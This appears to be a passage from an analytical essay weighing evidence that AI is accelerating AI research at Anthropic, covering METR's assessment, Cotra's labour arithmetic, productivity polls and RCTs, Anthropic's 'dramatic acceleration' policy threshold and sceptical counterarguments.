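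Another rough check is to compare Anthropic's figures with the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. For the loop to sustain itself, each point on the Epoch index had to raise research effort by about 15%, and they had measured about 9%. According to METR's assessment, Anthropic's staff reported that their productivity doubled between their use of Claude Mythos 5 and October. If that took four months, Anthropic's own index rose by nearly 10 points in the same time, which gives a productivity gain of about 7% per point. This could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's and the productivity figures are poor evidence. Still, it suggests that reported productivity could double before the loop can sustain itself.

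### How much faster the researchers must be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why overall progress can double only if the researchers' own work speeds up much more than twofold. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Better models come from more training compute and from better algorithms. Since compute did not grow faster, algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast as before.
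2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace rises with the square root of labour, so a pace two to three times as fast needs four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the required increase in labour is perhaps tenfold.

Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days to work for each calendar day. Hiring could hardly have the same effect, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person.

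In her last step, Cotra argues that help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the pace at 29 points a year, because the problems get harder while people join the company at about the old rate. If that help grows faster than the problems get harder, progress speeds up, and she calculates that a naive extrapolation of this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027.

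Both extrapolations assume that nothing else slows progress. METR tentatively found that no serious bottleneck is near, but this gives them only weak support, and the details behind the finding are redacted. The step from a doubled pace to a tenfold increase in labour also depends on the square root. If labour could replace computing power more easily than Cotra assumes, a smaller increase in labour would be enough.

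### Feeling twelve times faster

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. Under Cotra's assumptions, this is close to what we would expect at a company that is only twice as fast overall. Algorithms would improve about 3.5 times as fast, which is the square root of 12. If they provide half of all progress and the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress is about 2.2 times as fast.

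The agreement is only as reliable as the polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence. People voted by adding an emoji to a message and had no reason to think hard about the answer. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey at Anthropic for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative.

A 2025 METR study showed how badly people can judge such effects. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Afterwards the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. Similar impressions at Anthropic therefore deserve little trust.

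However, the error in the trial was too small to account for a twelvefold gain. The developers thought AI had cut their time to 0.8 times what it would have been, when it had raised it to 1.19 times that, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce a twelvefold gain to eightfold. But we have no reason to expect the factor to be the same for larger gains, and people may find it much harder to judge whether they are 12 times as fast than whether they have saved an hour.

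Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought these estimates understated the benefit, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and kept the tasks where they expected it to help most out of the study. The slowdown measured in early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to 2026, but the original trial still shows that developers' own estimates of their speed-up can be wrong.

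Other estimates for 2026 are lower than those from the polls. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* cast doubt on an earlier claim of a fourfold gain and put the increase in labour at about 1.55-fold. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code was as good as the old and no more verbose (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree.

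If Redwood's figure was right for April and Cotra's for October, the effect of AI on labour grew more than sixfold in half a year. More likely, at least one of the figures is far off. METR's estimate surprised Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

### Anthropic's own threshold

The speed-up has formal consequences for Anthropic because its safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. AI must also be a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

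In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2. But the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

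The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, and "not yet" would have given readers the wrong impression. Early in November, Anthropic stated in the documents for its share offering that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. After METR's assessment, Cotra argued that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It explained that it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

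Anthropic could meet its threshold in this way without conceding that AI had already doubled the pace, because expecting a doubling is enough. METR's figure does not show whether the threshold has been met either, because it compares the present with March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If progress was unusually slow in that period, it could now be twice as fast as METR's baseline and still less than twice the fastest earlier rate. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress, including where it stands against the policy.

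### A late arrival of an older speed-up

The blogger nostalgebraist gives a more sceptical account in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On the public Epoch index, the best scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when companies started training models to reason. Nearly all of this speed-up came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no such speed-up in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Each company's progress has therefore become about twice as fast once, and the two speed-ups have not combined into a fourfold gain.

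Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it compared types of model. On three of its four measures, reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then progress two to three times as fast, while the fourth showed no acceleration. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 break, because they were not yet good enough. Nostalgebraist asks why they should get credit for Anthropic's break, when the company may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did.

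This is a serious objection, and it fits METR's view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents heavily, so if agents can double the pace at one company, we would expect a second break at the other. The objection explains late 2026 less well. Reasoning training could have started the faster climb, and help from AI could now be sustaining it as the first gains run out. METR believes something like this, but its reasons are redacted.

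Later data could show which explanation is right. If Anthropic's line steepens again without a new training method, the speed-up cannot be a delayed benefit from reasoning. If the slope falls back towards 15 points a year, the sceptics will have been largely right.

### What is known about other companies

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI has published more about the use of AI in its daily work, including the rising share of research tasks that agents complete on their own. It aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Dprkay reads from one of OpenAI's charts that a researcher at the 90th percentile of use was consuming about $7,500 worth of AI output a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Over 250 working days, this comes to nearly $1.9 million per person at public prices, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably much lower. Spending can't keep doubling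 every five weeks for long, so cost may limit the speed-up if it depends on that growth.

*AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has also released figures for the perplexity of its basic language models over time and proposed them as a way to track the pace of progress. Perplexity can show whether models' text prediction is improving faster than before, but not whether AI is the reason.

Naam's argument about slower progress on real work is based on internal data from OpenAI and Google. He uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company has not released comparable detail. The best evidence for a doubled pace therefore comes from benchmarks at Anthropic, while ordinary work at OpenAI and Google provides the best evidence against a rapid takeoff. Both findings could be accurate, since a model can improve quickly at well-specified tasks while people still struggle to hand over the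 rest of their work.

Figures for the whole industry can also mislead, because they can accelerate when no company does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year throughout and Anthropic's about tenfold, and the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it grew. Similarly, the best score on a public index can start to climb faster because a company that was already improving quickly has taken the lead.
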